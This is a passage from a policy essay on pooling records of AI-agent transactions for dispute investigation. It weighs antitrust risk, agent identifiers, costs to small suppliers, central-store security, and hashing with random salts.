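Sharing technical information about threats carries less antitrust risk. In a 2014 policy statement, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Rivals can learn little about prices from a server address used in an attack, but a full record of the valve purchase would include the price, the quantity and the customer. Vendors therefore could not assume that the same reasoning covers the full record. They could reduce the risk by sharing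 only technical signs of abuse and deciding separately whether to close an account.

Requiring agent identifiers could also favour large companies. Chan and colleagues warn that if useful tools accepted only agents from approved deployers, users would feel pressure to choose those deployers, even ones that collected too much data. They point to Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that gives websites free security certificates, as a model for making identifiers available to everyone. They also suggest requiring identifiers only for high-risk tools or for businesses above a certain size.

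### Cost and the danger of one store

The costs would be harder for small suppliers to bear than for large firms. A bank or a large model vendor already employs people to investigate fraud, but a small supplier may have nobody who can export a trace. If both had to follow the same rules for joined records, the small supplier might stop accepting orders from agents. A central body could provide free software and do most of the analysis, but its members or taxpayers would have to pay for that.

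Security is the strongest argument against keeping all the joined records in one place. An intruder who broke in could read the emails, orders and payments of every participating company and learn which suppliers' agents are easy to mislead. Copies in several places would protect against loss but give intruders more places to attack.

Storing hashes instead of content reduces this danger, because the firm or the supplier would hand over the message itself only if a dispute arose.

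A hash does not always keep its content secret, though. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so a program that hashes ten million a second can try them all in ten seconds and find the match. The same attack works on a standard message in which only the account number is unknown. The companies can prevent it by adding a long random value to the message before hashing it, as long as they keep that value out of the central store and do not lose it.

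The store could hold even less, for example only a random identifier for each task and the names of the companies with records of it. An investigator would use this list to request each company's records, and would join them only when there was a dispute. The list would still reveal who does business with whom, so the store would need strict limits on searches. The store would also be useful only if the companies kept their own records and agreed, or were legally required, to produce them.
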